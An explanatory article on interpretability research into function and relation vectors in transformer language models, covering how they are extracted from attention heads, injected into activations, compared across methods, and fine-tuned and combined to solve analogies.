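# Combining task and relation vectors to steer language models toward new relations

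## What are task and relation vectors, and why combine them?

A relation vector is a list of numbers that represents a relation between two items, such as a word and its opposite. Researchers derive it from the internal activity of a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. If they add the vector for "opposite" to that activity while the model processes the word "rich", the model tends to answer "poor", even though the text contains no request for an opposite. Since 2023, researchers have built such vectors for grammatical relations (a verb and its past tense), factual ones (a country and its capital) and looser ones (a cause and its effect). More recently, they have asked whether a weighted sum of existing vectors can make a model apply a relation for which nobody has built a vector.

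### How a transformer completes a pattern

Take the text "hot: cold, tall: short, rich:". A reader sees that "poor" should come next. The language models in this research are transformers, a type of neural network, and they reach "poor" in four steps:

1. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding.
2. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, so that the vector at the last colon can come to carry something about "hot" and "cold".
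3. A second component of the layer, the multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately.
4. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Here "poor" should get a high one.

One run through these steps is called a forward pass, and the numbers the model computes during it are its activations. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model used repeatedly in this research, has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each.

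A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the vector at the last position after layer $\ell$ as

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the multilayer perceptron and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the $j$-th attention head. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a channel through which all layers communicate. In large models it can have tens of thousands of dimensions, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128, so two heads can add their results without disturbing each other. What a head has added stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

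The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same while it processes the prompt, but the two example pairs still make a large difference to its answer. This effect is called in-context learning. Todd and colleagues measured it on six simple tasks, counting only queries that GPT-J answered correctly after ten examples. With a zero-shot prompt, which contains the query and no examples, the model got 5.5% of the same queries right. The low score is unsurprising, since "rich:" alone could continue in many ways. The examples must therefore change the activations before the model predicts the next word, and a relation vector is an attempt to isolate that change.

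### Relations and the analogies that test them

In this research, a relation is a mapping from one word to another. For example, "opposite" maps "hot" to "cold", and "capital" maps "France" to "Paris". The order of the pair matters, so carpenter is to wood as mason is to stone, but not as stone is to mason (Turney, 2013, *Domain and Function*). Treating a relation as a mapping is a simplification, because a cause can have many effects, and some pairs fit a relation better than others ("cold" is a better opposite of "hot" than "cool" is). A pair can also stand in several relations, as "love" and "hate" do, since they are opposites and both are emotions.

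The usual test is the four-term analogy, "A is to B as C is to D", where A and B are the source pair and C and D are the target pair. The solver has to supply D, as in "blindness is to sight as poverty is to what?" *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors* (Kang, Wu and Lu, 2026) follows the psychologist Charles Spearman in dividing this into two steps. The solver first infers the unstated relation between A and B, then applies it to C. For a language model, this amounts to in-context learning from a single example.

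Analogies differ in how far apart their two word pairs are. "Furnace is to coal as woodstove is to wood" is a near analogy because all four words belong to the domain of heating. "Furnace is to coal as stomach is to food" is a far analogy, which holds only if the relation is read more abstractly. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* explains that the stomach "burns" food in the sense of digesting it.

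Many of the near and far problems in this research come from a brain-imaging experiment by Green, Kraemer and colleagues (2010), in *Connecting Long Distance*. They wrote 120 four-word sets in groups of three. The sets in each group share a source pair, which one set continues with a near analogy, one with a far analogy and one with a false analogy. More than 90% of 84 raters had to agree on whether the two pairs in a set came from the same domain. Green and colleagues also measured the distance between the pairs from word usage in a large body of English text. The 23 people in the scanner took longer over more distant analogies (a correlation of 0.36) but did not make reliably more errors.

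Far analogies are harder for language models. Kang and colleagues report that the larger models they tried scored 30 to 40% lower on difficult analogies, which include far ones, than on easy ones. They explain that a model can often solve a near analogy by association alone, since "woodstove" already suggests "wood". That is plausible, but "stomach" also suggests "food", so a model might solve a far analogy through a lucky association too.

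### Adding a vector to the activations

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can add a vector $v$ of the same dimension to it, a procedure called injection. While the model processes the zero-shot prompt "rich:", the researcher changes $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ to $\mathbf{h}_\ell + v$ at one layer, usually at the last position, and lets the remaining layers run as normal. The weights do not change, so the injection affects only that forward pass.

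Todd and colleagues first tried a very simple vector. They gave GPT-J many prompts with example pairs of opposites and averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12. When they added this average to the stream during zero-shot prompts with new words, the model produced the correct opposite 24.3% of the time. So the average carried at least some information about the task in a form that the later layers could use. The function vector, which they later built from the outputs of a few attention heads, works considerably better.

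In the same year, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) tried a close variant in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They took the residual-stream state at one position of a prompt with examples and used it to replace the corresponding state in a prompt without them. They called this state a task vector, borrowing the term from earlier work on model weights that had a similar motivation. Some of their tasks, such as picking the first item of a list, are not relations between words in the ordinary sense.

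"Task vector" can also mean the weights of a model fine-tuned for a task minus its weights before fine-tuning. Researchers such as Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, add these vectors together to merge the skills of several models. Adding such a vector changes the model's parameters for every input, whereas the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues change only the activations of a single run.

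### Word offsets and the linear representation hypothesis

The idea that a vector can represent a relation is older than transformers. Earlier language models also learned a vector for each word, and *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) found that the difference between two word vectors often captured how the words were related. For example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is very close to the vector for "queen". In general, the method completes "A is to B as C is to D" by finding the word whose vector is nearest to $B - A + C$. It correctly answered almost 40% of the paper's grammatical analogy questions.

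Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) later complicated this finding in *Analogies minus analogy test*, pointing out that two different regularities can produce it. The offsets from countries to capitals may point in a similar direction only because countries as a class differ from capitals as a class. In that case, the offset from France to London would fit about as well as the offset from France to Paris. Or there may be a regular transformation that takes each country to its own capital. Fournier and colleagues measured the two separately and concluded that the standard analogy test is flawed, but that several popular sets of word vectors encode real regularities.

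Adding a fixed vector to word embeddings cannot produce opposites, as Todd and colleagues show with a short proof. Suppose that adding $v$ to the embedding of any word gives the embedding of its opposite. Then $\text{hot} + v = \text{cold}$ and $\text{cold} + v = \text{hot}$. Adding the two equations gives $2v = 0$, so "hot" and "cold" have the same embedding, which contradicts the assumption that they are different words. The contradiction remains even if the sum only has to land nearer to the opposite than to the starting word. If $d = \text{cold} - \text{hot}$, the first case requires $v \cdot d > |d|^2/2$ and the second requires $v \cdot d < -|d|^2/2$, which cannot both hold. However, one fixed vector added inside GPT-J does produce opposites in both directions. It therefore cannot be acting as an offset between words, and the nonlinear layers after the injection must contribute to the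 result.

The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this idea, holding that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple formal version in which each concept $C_i$ that is present has its own vector $c_i$, and the activation is the sum of these vectors, $h = \sum_i c_i$. If this were exactly right, adding one or more concept vectors to an activation would add the corresponding concepts.

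How far the linear representation hypothesis is right depends on the version, and *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) separates three. The first is that concepts are linearly separable, meaning that a linear classifier can tell from the activations which value of a concept is present. The second, which is stronger, is that a concept has a consistent direction along which one can push the activations. The third is that vectors for simple concepts add up to vectors for composite ones. Combining relation vectors requires something like the third version, but separability, the best supported of the three, is not evidence for it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions whether the hypothesis, as usually stated, is falsifiable. It argues that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, the location in the model, the definition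 of the feature and the test data.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim that all features are universal and cleanly separate directions "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. Some features share a direction and others lie along curves, but many can be approximated by a direction over a useful range. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to try adding relation vectors together, though it gives little assurance that this will work for any particular relation.

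### Why combine vectors

Making a relation vector requires a set of word pairs that all show the same relation, and for most relations no such set exists. Kang and colleagues assembled 118 basis relations, the relations whose vectors they build and combine. The largest share, 79, came from a collection of abstract relations with only 20 to 30 usable pairs each. The 118 relations cover a wide range, but it is easy to find one they don't include. For example, nobody has compiled a list of pairs for the relation in "one is to five as soloist is to quintet."

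Turney argues that a vocabulary of $N$ words yields $N^2$ two-word combinations, most of which never occur even in a very large body of text, and that people keep inventing new ones. A system that stores a separate representation for each will always be short of data, so it has to construct new representations from familiar parts. Turney was writing about storing individual phrases and word pairs, but the argument also applies to relations. The shortage is especially severe in a four-term analogy, which supplies a single source pair rather than a set of examples from which to extract a vector. That pair can still indicate which familiar relations it resembles.

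Psychologists had already proposed that people might code relations in this way. Lu, Wu and Holyoak (2019), in *Emergence of analogy from relation learning*, built a computational model, BART, that learns 79 abstract relations one at a time, each from about 20 good example pairs and about 70 counterexamples, with every word given as an embedding. BART then estimates the probability that a new pair is an instance of each relation, and these 79 probabilities are its code for the pair. The pair "hot : cold" scores high on the relation "contradictory", while the probabilities for "abundant : scarce", a less typical case, are spread over more relations, including several kinds of similarity. To solve an analogy, BART compares the source pair's code with that of each candidate target pair and picks the closer match.

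BART answered 84% of 80 two-option analogy problems correctly, matching the average of a group of 57 people. The word-offset method reached 69%. BART did worse than people on opposites. Nearly all the word pairs were new to BART, but the problems used the same general types of relation it had learned, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle other types of relation.

A smaller demonstration shows more clearly that a code of this kind depends heavily on which relations are in the pool. BART correctly matched "blindness: sight" with "poverty: money" rather than with "finance: money". When Lu and colleagues reversed every pair, it failed, because the reversed pairs no longer scored high on several of the relations it had learned. It succeeded again once they added the converse of each learned relation to the pool, which took no further training.

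BART's list of probabilities lies outside any language model, so there is nothing in it to inject. Kang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on BART, supply the missing step. They use the source pair to set a weight $w_z$ for each basis relation $z$, multiply the vector $\mathbf{v}_z$ for that relation by its weight, and add up the results:

$$\mathbf{v}_C = \sum_z w_z \mathbf{v}_z$$

The sum is a composite function vector, which has the right form for injection into the model. BART's code was used only to choose between two finished pairs, whereas the composite vector has the harder task of leading the model to produce the missing word from its whole vocabulary. Turney warns that a vector of fixed length can hold only so much information, so adding more and more vectors together eventually loses some of what they contained. How soon that happens with 118 relations depends on the weights,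 which may leave only a few relations with much influence on the sum.

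## How is a vector for one relation extracted from a model?

An average of the residual stream over prompts with examples contains everything the model's components have added by that layer, much of which has nothing to do with the relation. To get a cleaner vector, Todd and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry the relation. They searched only among heads because only heads can move information from the example pairs to the last token.

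### The function-vector recipe

Todd and colleagues find these heads with causal mediation analysis, which means changing one component at a time and observing the effect on the output. For a task such as "opposite", the procedure is:

1. Run the model on 100 prompts, each with ten correct example pairs and a query that the model answers correctly.
2. Record what each head adds to the residual stream at the last token, and average this over the prompts.
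3. Write 25 further prompts and shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "short" may follow "hot" and the pairs show no consistent relation.
4. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace the output of one head with its average from step 2.
5. Measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every head, prompt and task, and keep the heads with the largest average rise.
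7. Add up the step 2 averages of the heads that remain.

In symbols, let $\bar{a}^t_{\ell j}$ be the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ over the correct prompts for task $t$, and let $f(p)[y]$ be the probability that the model gives to the word $y$ after the prompt $p$. For a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ with the right answer $y$, the causal indirect effect of the head is

$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^t_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

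Suppose the model gives "poor" a probability of 0.10 after a shuffled prompt, and 0.16 when one head has its average output. The effect of that head on that prompt is then 0.06. The mean of these effects over all shuffled prompts and tasks is the head's average indirect effect. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of heads that score highest, the function vector for task $t$ is

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^t_{\ell j}$$

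The shuffled prompts have the same format and kinds of words as the correct ones but lack the link between each word and its answer, so a head that restores the right answer probably carries information about that link. The method works less well when the model can guess the answer even from shuffled prompts. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, repeated the procedure on Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion parameters. After shuffled prompts, the right answer had an average probability of 0.35 for opposites and 0.04 for translation into French. Any head can therefore raise the probability of an opposite by less, which makes the ranking of heads noisier.

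GPT-J has 448 heads, and Todd and colleagues scored them on 18 tasks, which took about 200,000 forward passes. They kept ten heads, because adding more did little to improve the vectors for most tasks. For larger models they kept more, up to 100 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) likewise finds that most heads score close to zero and only a few have a measurable effect. Most of GPT-J's ten heads are in its early and middle layers, and from the last token they attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The choice of heads also seems fairly stable. When Adler and colleagues ran the procedure on GPT-J one task at a time, they recovered seven or eight of the original ten heads for each of three tasks. Later papers have adopted the scoring method, including *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), which applies it to 37 tasks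 with 100 prompts each.

Todd and colleagues use the same set of heads for every task, so the vectors for "opposite" and "capital" differ only in the average outputs of those heads. This makes it more reasonable to add vectors for different tasks. They also tried this, with mixed results.

Todd and colleagues inject the finished vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the model, which is layer 9 in GPT-J. Six of the ten heads come after layer 9, one of them in layer 24, so the injection supplies their output earlier than the model would produce it. They justify this by noting that nearby layers share a vector space and that swapping adjacent layers of a transformer changes little. This argument is reasonable for a head in layer 11 but harder to accept for the one in layer 24.

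### How well the vectors work

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors on six tasks: opposites, capitalization, capitals of countries, English to French, present to past tense, and singular to plural. They injected the vectors into zero-shot prompts and into prompts with ten shuffled examples. The table gives the average accuracy, again counting only queries that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples.

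| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Because of how the queries were chosen, 57.5% means that the vector recovers somewhat more than half of what GPT-J can do with ten examples. Including the other queries changed the results little. The average of the whole residual stream, tested in the same way, reached only 9.5% on zero-shot prompts but 79.5% on prompts with shuffled examples. Zero-shot prompts are the harder test because shuffled examples already show the model what format and what kind of word to produce.

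On 34 other tasks, the zero-shot average was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2, but results varied widely by task. In GPT-J, the vectors had little effect for synonyms, the sport an athlete plays, the sentiment of a sentence, or changing a first letter to lower case. Among the six main tasks, a separate measurement gave 83.2% for capitals but only 19.7% for the past tense.

The heads may contain the information even when the score is low. Adler and colleagues used the same ten heads of GPT-J but doubled the injection strength, and the model got the past tense right on all of their test queries. They also used different word pairs and another prompt format, so the results are not strictly comparable, but the gap is far too large to be explained by noise.

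Exact scoring also counts some successes as errors. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) examined 41 answers that were scored as wrong when they steered a model toward opposites. In 26 of them, the model gave either a synonym of the expected word, such as "intelligent" instead of "smart" as the opposite of "dumb", or a prefix such as "un-" that could have begun a correct answer. With these counted as correct, they reported an accuracy of 96%.

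### Why late injection fails

For most tasks, the function vectors of Todd and colleagues work best when injected in the early or middle layers, and they have almost no effect in the last layers. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 80 layers, accuracy drops sharply when the vector is injected after layer 48. The drop is steepest in the largest models, where the vectors also work best.

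Todd and colleagues infer that a function vector affects the choice of word indirectly, and they describe it as triggering a procedure that later layers carry out. If the vector were an offset that turned the representation of "France" into that of "Paris", it would work equally well when added at any layer, because the residual stream would carry it to the output. But it fails when added at the last layer, so its effect must depend on processing in the layers after the one where it is added. They contrast function vectors with the word offsets that other researchers have found in transformers, which work best in late layers and hardly at all in early ones.

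A vector of fixed size may have less effect in the late layers because a great deal has accumulated in the residual stream by then. This could explain part of the decline, but it would suggest a gradual decline, and the observed drop is abrupt. Opposites also support the paper's interpretation, because no fixed word offset can produce them in both directions.

A further experiment is less clear-cut than they suggest. When they converted the function vectors into word probabilities, the vector for capitals favored "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the one for opposites favored "lesser", "counterpart" and "wrong". They then built a new vector for each task that gave almost exactly the same word probabilities, and injected it instead. For capitals, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 29.0%, so the original vector must contain more than a list of likely words. But for opposites it fell only from 48.2%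 to 39.6%, and for French from 44.7% to 42.0%, so in those two tasks matching the original vector's word probabilities preserved most of its accuracy.

### Copying a whole state

Hendel and colleagues extract a task vector without searching for attention heads. They write each example with an arrow, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", and end the prompt with a dummy query such as "Plum →". After a chosen number of layers, they save the residual-stream state at the final arrow. Then they run the model on the real query alone, "Corn →", and replace the state at its arrow, at the same layer, with the saved one. The model then runs the remaining layers as normal and should output "Yellow".

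The dummy query keeps information about the real query out of the vector. The early layers can use the query when they compute the state at the arrow, so a vector taken from a prompt ending in "Corn →" might contain the answer for corn as well as the rule. In the second run, overwriting the state at the arrow also erases everything the model had computed there, so the later layers have to get "Corn" from its own position and combine it with the saved state.

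Hendel and colleagues tested this on 18 tasks in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, choosing the layer for each model on separate development data. The best layer was always around the middle of the model. With task vectors, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt, while without either they reached only 10 to 20%. In GPT-J, the task vector raised accuracy on naming capital cities from 19% to 72%, compared with 80% when the prompt included examples. On converting letters to lower case, accuracy was only 46% with the task vector, compared with 100% with examples.

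When the task vector conflicted with the examples in the prompt, the model usually followed the vector. With past-tense examples in the prompt and a vector taken from a prompt for "-ing" forms, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

The results of Hendel and colleagues look better than those of Todd and colleagues, but the tasks, prompts and baselines differ too much to rank the two methods. For combining relations, it matters more whether a method replaces the model's state or adds to it. A saved state contains everything at that position, including a trace of the dummy query and whatever the model computes at every arrow, whatever the text. Adding two such states together includes all of this twice.

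### Subtracting what is common to all text

Even a single averaged state has this problem when a researcher adds it to a running model, which already has its own share of the common material. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, offer a simple remedy. They describe each activation $x_i$ on a set of texts with some shared property as

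$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i$$

where $f$ represents the property, $\alpha_i$ is its strength in that text, $b$ is an offset present in all the model's activations, and $v_i$ is everything particular to the text. If the $v_i$ are independent and vary around zero, they cancel out in a large average, which leaves a multiple of $f$ plus $b$. The average activation over ordinary training text is approximately $b$. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves the property, and this subtraction is called mean-centring.

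The offset can be large enough to obscure the rest of the vector. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL, an older model, over stories of three genres and looked at which words each average favored. Without centring, the averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports all gave the same list of words, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After centring, the fantasy vector favored "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports vector favored "victorious" and "triumph".

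They then applied mean-centring to the plain residual-stream average on the six tasks of Todd and colleagues. At layer 15 of GPT-J, zero-shot accuracy rose from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from the capitals and French tasks, and the other four improved only slightly. Mean-centring helped in most layers, but the size of the offset in a layer did not predict how much it helped. The uncentred 29.2% is already about three times what Todd and colleagues report for their average at layer 9, another sign that accuracy depends heavily on the layer. Mean-centring narrows the gap to the function vector with little extra computation, since it needs no shuffled prompts and no search.

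### Choosing the heads and placing their outputs

The function-vector method requires choosing which attention heads to use and where to put their outputs back into the model. In 2026, several researchers varied one or both of these choices.

Much of the cost of causal mediation comes from testing every head in its own forward pass. A gradient gives an approximation for all heads at once, because it tells how much the probability of the right answer would change with a small change in each head's output. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) multiplies this gradient by the difference between the head's average output on correct prompts and its output on the corrupted one:

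$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) \approx \nabla_{a_{\ell j}} f(\tilde{p})[y] \cdot \left(\bar{a}^t_{\ell j} - a_{\ell j}(\tilde{p})\right)$$

The estimate is exact only if the probability changes linearly between the two outputs, which it may not do in a nonlinear model.

Pham and colleagues used a more elaborate method, layer-wise relevance propagation. It works backward from the predicted answer and divides the credit for it among the parts of the model, with special rules for the nonlinear components that make ordinary gradients noisy. They prompted the models with instructions such as "Find the antonym" instead of examples, and marked by hand the words that define the task. They built each vector from the 20 heads through which these words contributed most to the answer. They tested 47 tasks on three models with three to eight billion parameters.

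Relevance propagation raised average accuracy by up to 19.4 percentage points over causal mediation and was about 500 times faster. It was more accurate only when one set of heads had to serve all tasks, as in the original method. When the researchers picked separate heads for each task, causal mediation did about as well. The two methods chose mostly different heads, and the few they shared were all in the middle layers. A head's absence from a selection is therefore weak evidence that it is irrelevant to the task.

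Adler and colleagues select heads in a third way, which resembles mean-centring applied to one head at a time. Their prompts end in a colon, so they estimate what each head adds at a colon in ordinary text and subtract this from its average output on the task prompts. They call the difference the head's deviation and keep the ten heads with the largest deviations. Selecting heads this way takes only one forward pass per prompt. They can then inject either the selected heads' deviations or their plain averages.

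They compared this with causal mediation on six tasks in Gemma-2-2B. They extracted each vector from 20 word pairs, tested it on 40 others, and repeated this with three different splits. The table shows how often the model correctly answered a zero-shot prompt when they injected the sum of ten heads' vectors at one layer.

| Task | Heads by causal mediation, plain averages | Heads by causal mediation, deviations | Heads by deviation, plain averages | Heads by deviation, deviations |
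|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Language of a country | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Currency of a country | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

Neither way of choosing heads is better for every task. Heads chosen by deviation are useless for capitals and currencies, while those chosen by causal mediation hardly work for French. The two methods have only two or three of their ten heads in common. Causal mediation tends to select heads in layers 12 to 15, and deviation tends to select heads in layers 6 to 9. For every task, choosing the heads by one method and building the vector by the other gives the best score or ties for it. Adler and colleagues have no explanation for this.

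In GPT-J, by contrast, the choice of selection method hardly matters. The deviation method picked four to seven of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues had published, depending on the task, and both sets did equally well on all three tasks tested. Ten heads chosen at random reached at most 1%, so the equal results don't mean that any heads would work. Findings about head selection in one model may not hold in another.

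The evidence is more consistent on where to inject the vector. Pham and colleagues put each head's average output back at that head's own location, instead of adding the sum of these outputs at one layer. This distributed injection worked better for every model and every way of selecting heads, by up to 15.6 percentage points. Adler and colleagues got a similar result on Gemma-2-2B, where injecting at each head's own layer raised mean accuracy from 44.2% to 57.0%.

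Pham and colleagues suggest that distributed injection is closer to how the model works, since each output arrives where the model would normally produce it. This seems partly right, but distance from the usual layer cannot be the whole reason. In the experiments of Adler and colleagues, summing the vectors reduced accuracy by almost the same amount for both selections of heads, although one selection lay much further from the injection layer. Distributed injection is also somewhat less convenient, because it represents the relation with ten or twenty vectors, each with its own location, and combining relations requires weighting and adding these vectors head by head.

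In a small enough model, extraction may yield only part of the relation. Adler and colleagues injected deviations for "capital" into GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The model then named a capital city for all 120 test queries, but it was the wrong city every time except for one lucky guess. With examples in the prompt, GPT-2 small gets 54% of capitals right, so the vector lacked something that the prompt supplies. Fournier and colleagues drew the same distinction for word offsets, between the right class of answer and the right answer. The plain averages produced no capitals at all.

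### What each example contributes

Function vectors are averages over many prompts, which hides what happens within any one prompt. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore study the function vector of a single prompt, which is the sum of what the selected heads add at that prompt's last token. They ask whether this vector can be split into one part per example.

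To isolate the part that comes from one example, they block attention so that the last token can attend only to that example and the query. They call the resulting vector $v_i$ for the $i$-th example, and then look for weights $w_i$ such that

$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights depend on an example's place in the prompt and are the same for a whole batch of prompts, so the researchers cannot adjust them to fit each case. The reconstructed vector is still close to the real one, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 would mean the same direction, and the sum accounts for at least 87.5% of the variance. Injecting the reconstructed vector into zero-shot prompts recovers most of the accuracy of the real one. These results come mainly from Gemma-2-2B with three to ten examples, on simple tasks that map one word to another.

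If the same holds for the models Todd and colleagues used, each of their function vectors is roughly a weighted sum of about a thousand contributions, from 100 prompts with ten examples each. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly proposes that task vectors are linear combinations of the examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to how the vector forms. The later layers, which turn it into an answer, may still combine its parts nonlinearly.

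Some examples count more than others. Wang and colleagues mixed clear examples with ambiguous ones, which fit more than one task. In capitalization, for instance, a word that already begins with a capital letter fits both "capitalize" and "copy". In one experiment on the past tense, three of ten examples were clear. In the intact model, where each example can draw on those before it, the selected heads gave the clear examples 61% of their attention. When the researchers prevented the examples from attending to one another, that share was 32%, barely more than the 30% an equal split would give.

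Wang and colleagues then asked whether this makes the vector better because the heads attend to better examples, or because the examples carry better information. They took the attention pattern and the information each from either the intact model or the version with isolated examples, and extracted vectors for all four combinations. Changes in where the heads attend usually mattered more and improved the vectors more consistently, while changes in the information sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

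Choosing the word pairs is therefore part of the method for extracting a relation vector. The forum post *The imposters among us: function vectors that ace every check* describes how this can go wrong. Its experiment used prompts containing only a few different months to extract vectors from Llama-3.2-3B for moving a given number of months forward. The vectors looked sound because those from separate halves of the prompts were nearly identical (cosine similarity of at least 0.99) and injecting them tripled zero-shot accuracy. But they had captured a different task, and made the model name a month next to the one in the query regardless of how many months forward it was supposed to move.

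## What does fine-tuning a relation vector change?

Kang and colleagues use the extracted function vector only as a starting point and train its entries on word pairs while keeping the model frozen, because extraction doesn't test whether a slightly different vector would steer the model better. The fine-tuned function vector steers the model much better, but it is no longer a record of what the model computed.

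### The training procedure

For a relation $z$ such as "opposite", the training runs as follows:

1. Start with $\mathbf{v}_z$ equal to the extracted function vector.
2. Give the model the first word of a training pair, such as "rich", with no examples.
3. Inject $\mathbf{v}_z$ at layer 12.
4. Compute a loss, which is high if the model gives "poor" a low probability.
5. Work backward through the frozen layers to find how each entry of $\mathbf{v}_z$ affects the loss, and change the entries slightly to reduce it.
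6. Repeat with the other pairs, going through the whole set several times.

The loss is

$$L_z = \text{CE}(y_{\text{pred}}, y_{\text{true}}) + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{v}_z \rVert$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct word. It is about 3.0 when the model gives "poor" a probability of 5%, and 0.7 when it gives 50%. The second term penalizes the length of the vector, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Without a penalty, training could produce a vector so long that the query word has little effect on the prediction.

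Kang and colleagues fine-tuned relation vectors for GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), GPT-J, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They chose layer 12 in all four models because the extracted vectors worked best there. They used the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.01 and went through the training pairs 25 times for GPT-2, ten times for GPT-J and five times for the Llama models. Since each step uses one pair per relation, a GPT-J vector with ten training pairs gets only about 100 updates. They repeated everything five times with different samples of word pairs.

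For simple relations, such as a country and its capital, Kang and colleagues had hundreds or thousands of pairs. They used 70% to extract the vector, 10% to fine-tune it and 20% to test it. The 79 abstract relations, from the SemEval-2012 collection, had far fewer pairs, and each got ten for fine-tuning and three to five for testing. The remaining pairs were too few to extract a separate vector for each relation, so the researchers pooled them and extracted one for each of ten broad types of relation. The relation between "joke" and "laughter" (cause and effect) therefore starts from the same vector as the one between "antidote" and "poison" (prevention), and only fine-tuning separates the two.

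### Gains in accuracy

The table gives each model's average accuracy on its own, with the extracted vector, and with the fine-tuned vector. For the simple and complex tasks, an answer counts as correct only if it is the model's top prediction. For the SemEval relations, the expected word only has to be among the top five, so the last column is not comparable with the others. The complex tasks are sorting news headlines by topic, answering multiple-choice questions, and judging the sentiment of a sentence.

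| Model and vector | Simple, shuffled examples (top-1) | Simple, zero-shot (top-1) | Complex, zero-shot (top-1) | SemEval, zero-shot (top-5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 26.5% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| with extracted vector | 52.6% | 16.7% | 0.7% | 11.1% |
| with fine-tuned vector | 57.4% | 61.8% | 61.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-J alone | 40.7% | 5.1% | 35.4% | 8.8% |
| with extracted vector | 83.7% | 54.1% | 44.1% | 30.2% |
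| with fine-tuned vector | 88.1% | 87.2% | 63.3% | 60.8% |
| Llama 2 alone | 29.2% | 13.3% | 16.9% | 8.2% |
| with extracted vector | 83.0% | 68.5% | 26.0% | 42.8% |
| with fine-tuned vector | 86.6% | 88.8% | 76.0% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 18.1% | 2.8% | 23.7% | 11.1% |
| with extracted vector | 71.0% | 65.9% | 9.8% | 32.7% |
| with fine-tuned vector | 81.3% | 90.0% | 79.8% | 60.8% |

Fine-tuning improves accuracy in every setting, but on the simple relations it helps much more with zero-shot prompts (20 to 45 percentage points) than with shuffled examples (4 to 10 points). GPT-2 gains only 5 points with shuffled examples and ends at 57.4%, so a lack of room to improve doesn't fully explain the smaller gains. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning mostly adds information about what kind of answer to give, which shuffled examples already supply and the extracted vector conveys poorly.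 Vectors trained only on zero-shot prompts may also work less well with other prompts.

*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) gives the first explanation some support. It replaces the examples in a prompt with two trained vectors, which it adds to the input embeddings of a frozen model. The paper finds that one vector, which acts on the last prompt token and the cue for the answer, sets a shared answer format.

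On SemEval, the extracted vector represents a whole type of relation, while the fine-tuned one is specific to a single relation. The rise from 30.2% to 60.8% in GPT-J therefore combines the effects of training and of using a more specific vector, which Kang and colleagues don't separate. The result is still useful in practice, because ten pairs are enough to train a specific vector, while extraction could supply only a general one.

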